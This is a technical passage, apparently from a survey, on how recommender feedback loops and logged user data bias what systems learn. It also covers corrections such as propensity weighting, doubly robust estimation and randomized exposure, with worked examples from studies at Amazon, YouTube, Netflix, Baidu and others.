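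Because the popular posts were also short, Xing and colleagues tested popularity and length separately on Llama 3. Choosing posts by popularity alone lowered its science score by 16.6 points compared with the control, and choosing them by length alone lowered it by 10. For long texts, length mattered more than popularity. Popularity therefore had its own effect, though the study doesn't establish which features of the popular posts did the harm. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, and contained more references to the writer.

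The experiment used a far higher share of popular text than a model would normally encounter. Only about 3% of the posts in the original collection had more than 500 responses. Llama 3 scored 71.2 on the science questions when junk made up 20% of the training text, compared with 72.1 when there was none. Training at a tenth of the usual learning rate also reduced the damage considerably. Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter posts and the models they tested.

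The study shows that choosing text by engagement can change how a model behaves, even when nobody trains the model to seek engagement. None of its tests measured whether a model had learned what people value. A post reaches 500 responses partly because people like it and partly because an algorithm or a large following gave it a wide audience, and the study didn't separate these causes.

Later researchers have used the same approach to test ways of filtering training data. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method for picking good examples out of a pool that was 90% junk. About 88% of the examples it picked were good, compared with 65% for a competing method. But the junk included text fragments and posts stuffed with web links, so the result doesn't show whether popularity itself does harm.

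## What happens when a recommender learns from choices it shaped?

Most of the language models in the last two sections learned from a log that another system had shaped. A recommender learns from its own log, and each new version produces the data for the next one. Errors can persist or build up in ways that a single round of training wouldn't reveal.

### Once round the loop

A recommender repeats four steps. It predicts how each user would respond to the available items, shows the items with the highest predictions, records what the user does, and retrains on the enlarged record.

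Suppose a podcast app has room to promote one programme to new users. Promoting a gardening programme would lead 10% of them to play it, and promoting a local history programme would lead 12% to play it. The app tries each programme on 50 people. Six play the gardening programme and four play the history programme, so the app estimates their play rates at 12% and 8%, and promotes gardening from then on. After 10,000 more showings, the estimate for gardening has fallen to its true rate of about 10%. The estimate for history is still 8% because the app has collected no new data on it, so the app keeps promoting the less appealing programme.

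A little bad luck is enough to cause this. Even with a true rate of 12%, a trial on 50 people would produce four or fewer plays about 27% of the time.

The app overrated the gardening programme and kept showing it, so people's responses corrected the estimate. It also underrated the history programme, but because it stopped showing that one, it got no more responses that could correct the error. Any system that always shows whatever it currently rates highest will tend to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates. More users won't help, because they all see the gardening programme. Ordinary testing, such as checking predictions against last month's log, won't help either, because the prediction for gardening is accurate and the log has no showings of the history programme to check.

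Chaney and colleagues point out that testing on such logs also favours new algorithms that resemble the old one. Many researchers compare recommenders using public ratings from MovieLens, a film website. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the behaviour of similar people, so other collaborative filtering algorithms will probably do well on its data.

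### A hundred simulated users

Nobody can observe people's true tastes on a real platform, so Chaney and colleagues built a simulation in which they set the tastes themselves. It has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at each time step. Every item has a fixed utility for every user, between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the item's attributes match the user's preferences. Users know about 98% of this utility in advance, and the recommender knows none of it. At each step, every user takes the item with the highest value of:

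known utility × rank^(−0.8)

The rank is the item's place in the recommended list. First place multiplies the item's utility by 1, second place by 0.57 and tenth place by 0.16. A user will therefore choose the first item over the tenth unless the tenth item's utility is more than six times as high. No user chooses the same item twice.

The researchers compared four common types of recommender. The popularity system ranks items by how many users have chosen them. Content filtering matches an item's attributes to a profile learned from the user's past choices, and social filtering uses the choices of the user's contacts. Matrix factorisation summarises the table of users and items with a few hidden factors, then uses them to predict the missing entries. For comparison, the researchers added a system that ranks items at random and an ideal one that ranks them by their true utility.

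Each system ran on two schedules. In the single-training schedule, users saw only new items in random order for 50 steps, the system trained once, and the simulation continued for another 50 steps. In the repeated-training schedule, this random phase lasted ten steps, and the system then retrained on all the data so far at each of the next 90 steps. (The paper also gives the length as 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to 100.) The results are averages over ten runs.

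The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how alike users' behaviour became. For two users, the index is the number of items both took divided by the number either took. If each took 50 items and 20 were the same, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. The researchers paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, then subtracted the index that the same users would have had under the ideal system from their actual index. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so only the excess counts as a distortion.

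When the systems were trained only once, paired users overlapped slightly more than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the excess soon faded. With repeated training, every system except the random one produced excess overlap that grew as retraining continued. Randomly paired users showed the same pattern, with the popularity system causing the most excess overlap and content filtering the least.

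The paper's title says this process decreases utility, and the evidence comes from differences between users. Those who did worst compared with the ideal system generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues conclude that recommenders can push some people toward choices that don't suit them. The same pattern could also arise if a system modelled some users badly and gave them whatever was common. The poor model would then cause both the overlap and the loss.

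These results depend on several assumptions. Users know almost exactly what they would enjoy, so the recommender influences them only through the order of the list. If rank had no effect on choice, there would be no loop, though the researchers report that their findings held for other versions of the rank formula. Users must also choose an item at every step, so they can't close the app when the list is poor. The systems treat every past choice as a sign of taste, without allowing for the ranking that helped to produce it. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the ranking's influence increased utility and reduced the excess overlap.

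The two schedules differ in more than how often the systems trained. The systems that trained once had 50 steps of data from before any recommendations, while those that trained repeatedly had ten. The systems that trained once could also recommend only items that existed when they trained, and users never took an item twice, so these systems' influence would probably have faded anyway. The steady growth of overlap within the repeated schedule is better evidence than this comparison that the loop itself does harm.

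In the simulation, users' choices grow more alike even though their tastes never change. An observer who inferred from those choices that the users' values were converging would be wrong.

### When interest runs away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) makes the opposite assumption, that each recommendation can change what the user likes. It represents a user's interest in an item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. A loop is degenerate if that number moves away from its starting point without limit. Under weak degeneracy, the number eventually passes any given distance from its starting point but may come back. Under strong degeneracy, it tends to plus or minus infinity.

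When a system keeps showing the same item forever, interest in that item is provably weakly degenerate if there is some level above which each showing has a chance of raising interest further, and below which each showing has a chance of lowering it further. (The proof also requires a technical condition about continuity.) This is easy to satisfy. If a coin toss decided whether interest rose or fell by one step at each showing, interest would be weakly degenerate even though nothing was reinforcing it.

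The proof of strong degeneracy adds two conditions. Each change in interest is limited in size, and once someone likes or dislikes an item strongly enough, showing it again strengthens that feeling on average by at least some fixed amount. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since interest would also grow without limit if every showing raised it by the same small amount, regardless of how the person already felt.

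A simplified version without chance shows how much depends on the person:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Here b is a constant push and k determines how current interest affects the change. Suppose b is zero and interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1, so that existing interest produces more interest, it reaches 117 after 50 showings. If k is −0.1, because the person gets tired of the item, it falls to 0.005. The recommender can speed up or slow down the growth in the first case, but it doesn't determine k.

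The certain way to prevent degeneracy is to show each item only a limited number of times. That's impossible with a fixed catalogue, because a system that makes recommendations endlessly must show at least one item endlessly. The catalogue therefore has to grow at least in proportion to time to rule out the worst case.

Growing the catalogue doesn't prevent degeneracy by itself, and better prediction can make the problem worse. In a simulation of a user who chose from five items at a time, with a catalogue of 100 items, the user's interests became extreme fastest when the system was given them exactly, more slowly when it had to learn them from clicks, and slowest when it recommended at random. When the catalogue grew, the system with exact information still caused degeneracy at every growth rate tested, because it kept recommending the same favourites.

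One learning method that did much better was the upper confidence bound, which gives a bonus to items the system knows little about. It shows the items with the highest value of:

estimated click rate + √( 2 ln f(t) / n )

In this formula, n is how often the system has shown the item, and f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)², where t is the time so far. The method would also lead the app to try the history podcast again. If the app showed gardening 10,000 more times without trying history, history's score would be about 0.82 and gardening's about 0.15, so the app would switch to history long before then. The drawback of such exploration is that some users see things the system expects them to like less.

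Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration together with a catalogue that grows at least linearly. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, which can show what could happen to people's interests but not how often it does. They acknowledge that a platform would need some way to measure interest, which it can't observe directly.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

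On a real platform, it is hard to separate the recommender's influence from the tastes it is meant to follow. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied this problem on Amazon, using nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their history through a Microsoft toolbar. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendation links, but some of those visits might have happened without the recommender. For example, someone who is looking at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have been about to search for a hat.

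To estimate how many clicks the recommender caused, the researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped. For example, when the author George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote *Tenth of December*, many people visited that book's page, and some clicked on his other books. But the show may have made people want those books too, so the researchers kept only the jumps during which direct visits to the recommended products, such as those from searches, stayed fairly steady. If people weren't seeking out those products more than usual, the recommendations must have caused the extra clicks.

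They required a product's traffic to reach at least five times its median, its level the day before and its average over the previous week. Direct visits to the recommended products could vary by no more than 30% of the size of the jump. This left 4,314 jumps, from which they calculated:

causal click rate = extra recommendation clicks / extra visits to the product

The result was about 3%. Suppose a group of products normally gets 1,000 visits and 120 recommendation clicks a day. On a day when visits jump to 6,000, it gets 270 clicks. The extra 5,000 visits produced 150 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the usual 1,000 visits would produce 30 clicks, so the recommender caused at most 25% of the usual 120.

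In the real data, the share was also about 25%. Sharma and colleagues call the other three-quarters convenience clicks, because the recommendation only gave people an easier route to something they would have found anyway. If the same share applied to all of Amazon's recommendations, they would account for about 8% of its traffic instead of 30%. A randomised experiment on 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site had found that recommendations increased page views by 5–9%. This makes the estimate more believable, even though the experiment was at a different company.

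The 25% is meant as an upper limit, but that holds only if people who arrive during a jump use recommendations much as other visitors do. If they come for one book and leave, the true share is higher. The researchers found that these visitors were, if anything, more interested than usual in the type of product they were viewing, but that doesn't show how willing they were to browse. Requiring steady direct visits also favoured products whose recommendations attracted little interest, which would lower the estimate. The study covered only "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations, which Amazon didn't personalise to the viewer.

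Convenience clicks are in one way more useful for value learning, because they reflect demand that existed without the recommender, but the log doesn't record which clicks they are.

### Bots that replay real histories

A simple count overstated the recommender's influence on Amazon, and people have both overstated and understated it on YouTube. Suppose 40% of the videos a man watches are highly partisan, month after month, while the figure is 20% for a bot that has the same viewing history but clicks only on recommendations. A researcher who ran only the bot might blame YouTube for the 20%, while one who had only the man's viewing record might see a steady 40% and conclude that YouTube's recommendations had no effect. A researcher with both figures could see that the recommendations are less partisan than what the man watches.

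*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison. The researchers took 125 real viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one clicked the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one a random recommendation from the homepage.

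On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied the real user. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first phase. For the bot that clicked the top recommendation, 30 more far-right videos were associated with a gap about one standard deviation of the partisanship scores wider. The results were similar for people who watched mostly far-left channels.

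In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist user watched. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. This recommender was able to revise its estimate of a user's taste because the bots chose videos for themselves. The podcast app never gets this correction because its new users see only one programme.

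Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that blindly following the recommendations leads to more moderate viewing than real users' choices do. It doesn't show what those users would have watched without recommendations, because the bots copied the viewing histories of people who could see recommendations. If two of the thirty videos in a sidebar were extreme and a user always picked those two, a bot that clicked at random would look moderate, even though the recommender had supplied every extreme video the user watched.

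The bots also ran in early 2023, several years after YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of borderline content, so the results don't cover the earlier system. The bots did months' worth of viewing in two or three days. The partisanship scores describe whole channels, not individual videos.

### Taste and targeting at Netflix

A platform's own researchers can separate taste from influence more directly because they know what each user saw. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of about two million Netflix users among roughly 7,000 titles. In their model, a title's appeal is the sum of its match with the user's taste, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and random noise. To estimate the bonus, they compared users who were indistinguishable in the recommender's data but saw different recommendations, partly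 because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn from the results.

They then asked why someone who gets a recommendation for a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. They divided the difference into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| Selection: the person was already more likely to watch it | 51.3% |
| Exposure: the effect a recommendation would have on an average user | 6.8% |
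| Targeting: the extra effect on the people Netflix chooses | 41.9% |

Crediting the whole difference to the recommender would overstate its effect by about a factor of two. An experiment that recommended titles to random users would understate the effect, because it would measure only the exposure effect, which is about a seventh of the effect that recommendations have on the people who normally get them.

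To check the model, the researchers randomly divided users into groups of about a million and made some kinds of title more prominent for each group. The model's predictions of what people would switch to, including watching nothing, had a correlation of 0.86 with what people did. This is good evidence that the model can predict substitution between titles. The division into three parts still depends on the model's assumptions, including that recommending a given title adds the same bonus for everyone.

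Improving a recommender's algorithm can reduce its dependence on hits, although Chaney and colleagues' simulation might suggest that years of learning from its own logs would increase it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at Netflix, which compared 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some had a version of the recommender frozen at the start, while others received every improvement Netflix made during the period. The improvements shifted viewing from the most popular 5% of titles toward moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half. The sum of the squared shares of all titles, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. Total viewing time rose by 0.37%.

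Aridor and colleagues explain this as a correction of popularity bias. When a system has little data about a title, it recommends hits instead, and a better algorithm needs less data to find the people who would enjoy a less popular title. The least popular titles gained little because even the improved system had too little data on them, which is the podcast app's problem on a larger scale.

The experiment doesn't refute the simulation, because it compared two versions of a recommender, not a system with a feedback loop and one without. It also measured how widely viewing was spread across titles, while the simulation mainly measured how much users' choices overlapped. Chaney and colleagues found that the two measures can differ, since matrix factorisation and content filtering caused similar overlap but matrix factorisation concentrated choices more. Everyone who worked on the two Netflix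 studies was an employee or paid contractor of the company.

### Simulated users as a source of reward

Some newer recommenders are generative. They produce the next item directly, much as a language model produces the next word, instead of scoring a list of candidates. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, but this requires a reward for every item the model proposes, including items the user has never seen. One solution is to train a second model to imitate users and use it to compute the reward.

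In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator from the logs of a Chinese short-video platform. It is an eight-billion-parameter language model that reads a user's last 150 videos and reactions, then predicts whether the user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on another video. The researchers used it to train a smaller recommender. For each user's history, the recommender proposes eight items and the simulator predicts the user's response to each. Training then makes the recommender more likely to propose the items with the better predicted responses.

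No log contains this comparison, because a real person can't see eight different items from exactly the same starting point. But the eight responses are predictions, and their accuracy depends on what the old system showed people.

A simulator can learn something about an item that a user has never seen from the item's description and other people's reactions. For the teenager in the first section, whose feed contained only football, it may have data on other football fans who saw a string quartet. But the old system probably showed them the quartet because of some sign that they would like it, such as a search for violin lessons. If the simulator's data doesn't include that sign, it will overestimate how much the teenager would enjoy the quartet. If the system never showed chamber music to any football fan, the prediction is a guess based on how the model generalises, and the log contains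 no data that could confirm it.

The simulator's predictions of the five reactions were right 70.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the same language model before this training. Its scores for American film reviews on Amazon correlated at 0.70 with the ratings people gave, even though it was trained on Chinese videos. But people had chosen those films themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how well the simulator would do on films they would never have picked. The smaller recommender identified the film a user preferred from a set of candidates 42.8% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a model trained to imitate the simulator's written answers.

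The researchers also changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, and the simulator predicted less interest in similar items. This shows that the simulator uses the history, but not that a real person would react the same way. In a ten-step test, the new recommender earned the highest total reward, but that reward came from the same simulator used to train it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a test with live users and that their simulator doesn't model how a platform decides what to show.

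The Chinese technology company Tencent has tested a related method on live users. *GPR* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative system that chooses ads for Weixin Channels, a video service inside the app known abroad as WeChat. The paper notes that a model trained only on logs is limited to what "the historical policy" chose to show. To address this, the system proposes around 40 ads for each request in a simulated copy of the platform, and Tencent's own models score them by predicting clicks and purchases. The reward combines these predictions with expected revenue.

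The system chooses an ad in stages, from a broad category to a specific item. At each early stage, its reward includes a small bonus for picking a category the user has responded to before. This steers the system toward the user's past interests, because a category the user has never seen earns no bonus, however much the user might like it.

In the first live test, the new system increased the value of goods sold through ads by 2.11% compared with Tencent's older system. The increase was 2.97% for ads no more than three days old and 1.65% for older ads, so the system did well even with little past data. A later version replaced one training method with another that had scored higher in the simulator, and sales rose by a further 0.70%. The simulator had therefore ranked the two methods correctly, although Zhang and colleagues warn that gains in simulated reward don't translate directly into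 revenue.

Live tests like these show whether the chosen ads sell more on the whole, but not whether the simulator was right about the ads it rejected. If the simulator overrates a new ad, the system shows the ad, people ignore it, and the prediction models can learn from the mistake. But an ad it underrates may never appear, like the podcast on local history.

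## Can the data be corrected when the chance of being shown is known?

A platform can correct much of the distortion in its own log if it knows how likely it was to show each item to each person. The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each response by the inverse of this probability, called the propensity. If the platform showed a video to one in ten people of a certain kind, each response from that group counts as ten.

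### A worked example

Suppose, in an invented example, that a platform has 1,000 cyclists and 1,000 other users. If everyone saw a video about bicycle repair, 80% of the cyclists and 20% of the others would like it, or 50% overall. The platform shows it to 90% of the cyclists and 10% of the others, choosing at random within each group:

| | Cyclists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the video | 900 | 100 |
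| People who like it | 720 | 20 |
| Weight of each like | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.1 |
| Weighted likes | 800 | 200 |

The raw log has 740 likes from 1,000 viewers, or 74%. The weighted likes add up to 1,000, and dividing by all 2,000 users gives 50%, the true figure. In general, for N users:

estimate = (1 / N) × Σ response / propensity

The sum covers only the people who saw the video. A person with propensity e has a chance e of adding response / e to the sum, so on average each person adds their own response. This holds only if chance alone decided who saw the video within each group. If the platform also based that decision on something the log leaves out, the weights would be wrong.

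Now suppose the platform shows the video to only 0.1% of the others. On average one of them sees it, and a like from that person counts as 1,000 likes. About 82% of the time the platform records no like from this group, and the estimate is near 40%. About 16% of the time it records one, and the estimate is near 90%. Occasionally it records two or more, and the estimate is an impossible 140% or higher. The estimates still average 50% over many repetitions, but their standard deviation rises from about 2 percentage points to 22. The platform would need roughly 90 times as many users to restore the original precision.

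Engineers have two common ways to limit this variance. One is to divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of users, which prevents impossible values. But in the example, there is a 37% chance that none of the others sees the video, and the estimate is then 80%, the cyclists' rate. The other way is clipping, which caps the weights. With a cap of 100, the estimate would vary much less but average 41%.

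If the propensity for the others is zero, weighting can't help, because there are no responses to weight. The true average could be anything from 40%, if none of the others would like the video, to 90%, if all of them would. More users wouldn't narrow that range. The method therefore requires overlap, which means that every relevant kind of person had some chance of seeing every relevant item.

Knowing the propensities is therefore not enough. A recommender that always shows its highest-rated items has propensities of one or zero, so its engineers could know every propensity and still be unable to correct the log. The podcast app in the previous section had this problem once it stopped showing the history programme.

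### Songs and coats chosen at random

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used propensity weighting to predict people's ratings. They first ran a simulation based on MovieLens, filling in every missing rating and then revealing 5% of all the ratings. A four- or five-star rating was 64 times as likely to be revealed as a one-star rating.

They used this table to test deliberately flawed predictions. One set predicted five stars for many one-star films, and another predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. The first set was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order because nearly all the one-star ratings needed to detect the worse mistakes were missing. The weighted estimates, 0.102 and 0.026, matched the true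 errors to three decimal places.

In the simulation, the researchers had set the propensities themselves. To test the method on real people, they needed responses to items that chance had selected, and they used two datasets that contain them. In one, 15,400 Yahoo users gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs of their own choosing, and 5,400 users also rated ten random songs each. In the other, 290 online workers browsed a mock shop with 300 coats, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. The models learned from the ratings of chosen items and had to predict the ratings of random ones. These are their average squared errors:

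| | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Users chose which items to rate in both datasets, so Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate the propensities. For songs, they set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, and compared them with ratings of songs users had chosen. If one-star ratings were twice as common among random songs as among chosen songs, each one-star rating in the training data would count double. The error fell by 48% compared with the unweighted model, but that model was trained without the random sample, so some of the improvement probably comes from the sample itself. For coats, they estimated the propensities using only the characteristics of the shoppers and the coats, and the error fell by 9%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that even a small random sample helps a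 lot.

The estimated propensities don't have to be perfect. The error they cause depends on 1 − (true propensity / estimated propensity), so a response gets half the weight it should if the estimate is twice the true value, and double the weight if the estimate is half the true value. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, and it also reduces the variance.

### Results further down the page

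A search engine can list a result that the user never looks at. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, treat a click as the product of two probabilities:

P(click) = P(user looks at this position) × P(user clicks, having looked)

The first probability acts as the propensity, and its inverse is the weight on each click. To measure the propensity, the search engine sometimes swaps its top result with a lower one. Suppose a paper gets clicks from 20% of searchers in first place and from 5% when a swap moves it to sixth. Because the paper is the same and chance decided who saw the swap, people must look at sixth place about a quarter as often as first. A click on any result in sixth place should then count four times as much as a click on one in first.

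In simulations, a ranker trained this way kept improving with more data and approached the quality of one trained on complete expert ratings. Without the correction, more data made almost no difference. But on small datasets the uncorrected ranker did better, because the weights added so much variance. The 2025 thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* treats this as a safety problem, since a company could replace a good ranker with a worse one. It develops a training objective meant to guarantee that the new ranker is at least as good as the old one.

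Joachims and colleagues also tested their method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They ran swaps for a week and trained on three weeks of clicks, about 7,200 in all. They then merged the results of the corrected and uncorrected rankers into a single list and counted which ranker's results attracted more clicks. The corrected ranker won 95 comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006), which is good evidence that the correction helped on that site, at least as measured by clicks. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) also reports an improvement at eBay, using offline measures.

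### What happened on Baidu

The correction did much worse on a larger collection of real searches. Baidu sampled more than 1.2 billion search sessions in 2022 and later released them with expert ratings of the results for about 7,000 queries. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used these data to compare several ways of correcting for position.

Part of the experiment trained language models from scratch to rank results. The researchers scored each model by how well it placed the results that experts considered relevant near the top. A random order scores about 6.7:

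| What the model learns to predict | Uncorrected | Propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Clicks across the whole list | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Weighting made both models worse, and one of them ranked results worse than chance, even though it predicted clicks better than its uncorrected counterpart. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the corrections helped only slightly at best, and weighting sometimes made the models worse. BM25, an older formula based on matching words, beat every model the researchers had trained on clicks.

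Four ways of estimating the influence of position all indicated that people looked mostly at the top results, so the explanation can't be that position had no effect. Hager and colleagues offer several other possible explanations, including that users behave in more complicated ways than the formula allows. Two of these matter most for value learning.

One is a lack of overlap. The models learned from the top ten results, while the experts also rated documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. Users had little or no chance to click on these documents. Correcting for position can't supply the missing responses, because it only adjusts responses to results that appeared on the page.

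The other explanation is that users and experts may want different things. Someone halfway through a search may click on a page that an expert, who sees only the query, would rate as irrelevant. If so, a model that predicts clicks better may have learned more about users, and the expert ratings would be the wrong test. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Hager and colleagues limit their findings to Baidu's data.

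Later research hasn't changed this conclusion much. *RewardRank* (2025) describes a model that learns whether a page of results will get any clicks. The model scored 8.42 on Baidu's expert ratings, while the best propensity-weighted method in the paper's comparison scored 7.88. But Hager and colleagues' uncorrected language model had already scored 8.48, though in a different setup.

A better search engine can also produce less informative clicks. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studies models that learn the effects of position and relevance together. If the best result is always first, you can't tell from the log whether people click it because it is good or because it is first. A model can separate the two effects if documents sometimes change places, or if similar documents appear in different positions. The paper also cites research in which models trained on clicks got steadily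 worse as the engine that had collected the clicks got better.

### Correcting at every retraining

A recommender that retrains on its own log calculates how likely it is to recommend each item to each user, so unlike an outside analyst, it can save those probabilities and use them as propensities. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) use them to correct for the feedback loop. The recommender's past data influence its next recommendations only through its current estimates of users' preferences. So weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that the item was recommended, given those estimates, removes the loop's influence on what the system learns.

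Many recommenders never show a user the same item twice, so an item's propensity falls to zero once a user has seen it. Krauth and colleagues handle this by assuming that a person's response to an item stays the same over time. A rating from March can then be used for June, when the system could no longer recommend the item. This requires every pairing of user and item to have had some chance of being shown at some point. The assumption fails if recommendations change people's tastes, as in the example of the new chess player. For such cases, Krauth and colleagues suggest letting the model's estimates of preferences vary over time.

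In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, adapted from one by Chaney and colleagues, the correction reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for an earlier correction. However, the simulated recommender explored far more than a commercial one is likely to. Each of the about 900 items outside a user's top 100 was a tenth as likely to be recommended as one inside it, so nearly half of all recommendations came from outside the top 100.

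The correction made users' recommendations less similar to one another in a simulation built from MovieLens ratings, but in one that copied Chaney and colleagues' setup, it made them more similar than they were without correction. Training the system on randomly chosen items had the same effect in the second simulation, even though it removes the feedback loop, so the loop can't have caused the extra similarity in that case. Krauth and colleagues conclude that a model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data sometimes matter more than the loop. This weakens the earlier argument that feedback loops make users' choices more alike.

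### From items to texts

A language model can write texts that nobody has ever seen, so its developer needs to predict how people would respond to a new mix of texts. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, start from data in which each text has a number that measures a reader's response. Their method, causal preference optimization, trains the language model to maximise a weighted average over those data:

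average of [ π(text) / p(text) ] × response

Here π(text) is the probability that the new model would write the text, and p(text) is the probability that the text would appear in the data. Suppose the bookshop from the section on ad text shows text A to a random 30% of its readers and text B to the other 70%. The click rate is 2.0% for A and 2.6% for B. If a new model would write A 60% of the time and B 40%, each response to A counts double and each response to B counts 0.57 times. The weighted average is 2.24%, which is the click rate the new model would achieve with the same readers.

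The weights can make this average very noisy. Lin and colleagues therefore add an outcome model, m, which predicts the response from the text:

average of m(text) over texts the new model writes + average of [ π(text) / p(text) ] × (response − m(text)) over the data

The first part is a prediction, and the second corrects it using the outcome model's errors on the real data. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the outcome model is right.

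The bicycle video shows why. Among the users who aren't cyclists, let μ be the true rate of liking, m the predicted rate, e the true propensity and ê the propensity used in the calculation. The estimate for this group starts at m. A fraction e of the group sees the video, and each of them adds (response − m) / ê, which raises the average by (e / ê) × (μ − m). Subtracting the true rate μ leaves the average error:

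(e / ê − 1) × (μ − m)

The first bracket is zero if the propensity is right, and the second is zero if the prediction is right, so the whole error disappears in either case. Suppose both are wrong, with a predicted rate of 30% when the true rate is 20%, and a recorded propensity of 20% when the true propensity is 10%. The outcome model alone would be 10 percentage points too high and weighting alone would be 10 points too low, but the combined estimate would be only 5 points too high.

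Without overlap, some people have no chance of being shown the video, so e is zero for them. The formula then gives an error of m − μ, the outcome model's own error, because the doubly robust estimate for these people is just that model's prediction.

Lin and colleagues report that the doubly robust version performed well under difficult confounding, but the guarantee covers only causes that at least one of the two models takes into account. If the platform sent text A to keen readers and nobody recorded who they were, both models could be wrong in the same direction.

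### How much overlap can texts have?

Lin and colleagues consider the overlap condition unlikely to cause trouble. This is formally reasonable, because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. But the 0.1% group in the bicycle example also had a probability above zero, and the estimate was still useless.

The problem is worse for texts because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a new model makes every word of a 50-word text 10% more likely than it was in the original data, the text's weight is 1.1 to the 50th power, or about 117. At 20% per word, the weight is about 9,100. A few texts could then dominate the average. The more the new model differs from whoever wrote the original texts, the fewer of those texts provide useful evidence about it.

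Lin and colleagues also have to estimate the probabilities in the denominator, because nobody knows the true chance that a human copywriter would produce a particular sentence. Small errors in each word's probability multiply, as the weights do.

Overlap is more plausible if people respond to a few qualities of a text rather than its exact wording. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore state the condition as a requirement that every combination of these qualities could appear in the data. A developer could then predict how people would respond to a short, friendly, accurate answer from their responses to other answers with those qualities. But the developer has to know or discover which qualities matter, and predictions get worse when some combinations are rare, as in the earlier experiment on truthfulness and following instructions.

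Chat feedback is a better starting point than a log of human writing, because the developer's own model usually wrote the answers and its probability of giving each one is on record. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to pairs of answers. With enough data, the extended method gives the right result if the developer has correctly specified either the model that wrote the answers or the model of people's preferences. But the recorded probabilities can't correct for users choosing their own questions.

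### Leaving some exposures to chance

The surest way to get overlap is to randomize some of what people see. The podcast app could show the history programme to a random one in 20 of its next 40,000 new users. About 2,000 people would see it and about 240 would play it, so its measured play rate would be 12%, give or take 0.7 percentage points. This would show that the app's estimate of 8% was too low. If 8% had been right, the test would have lost about 40 of the 4,000 plays expected without it.

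That is practical for two programmes, but a service with a million items would need two billion showings to test each one as thoroughly, and far more to learn how each kind of person responds to each item. Random exposure therefore works best for learning about a few options, or about something that many items share, such as the effect of position. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), a paper on ranking ads, describes shuffling 1% of impressions at random to measure the effect of position, though its experiments only simulate this.

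Joachims and colleagues confine random exposure to a small pilot because it lowers the quality of the rankings and requires extra record-keeping. Loghmani also notes engineering, logistical and ethical difficulties. For example, a platform that randomly showed posts about dieting would show some of them to people with eating disorders.

A small random sample can still make a much larger ordinary log more useful, as the 2,700 random song ratings did. *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023) describes a family of methods that train on both, using the random data as a guide to what the biased data are missing.

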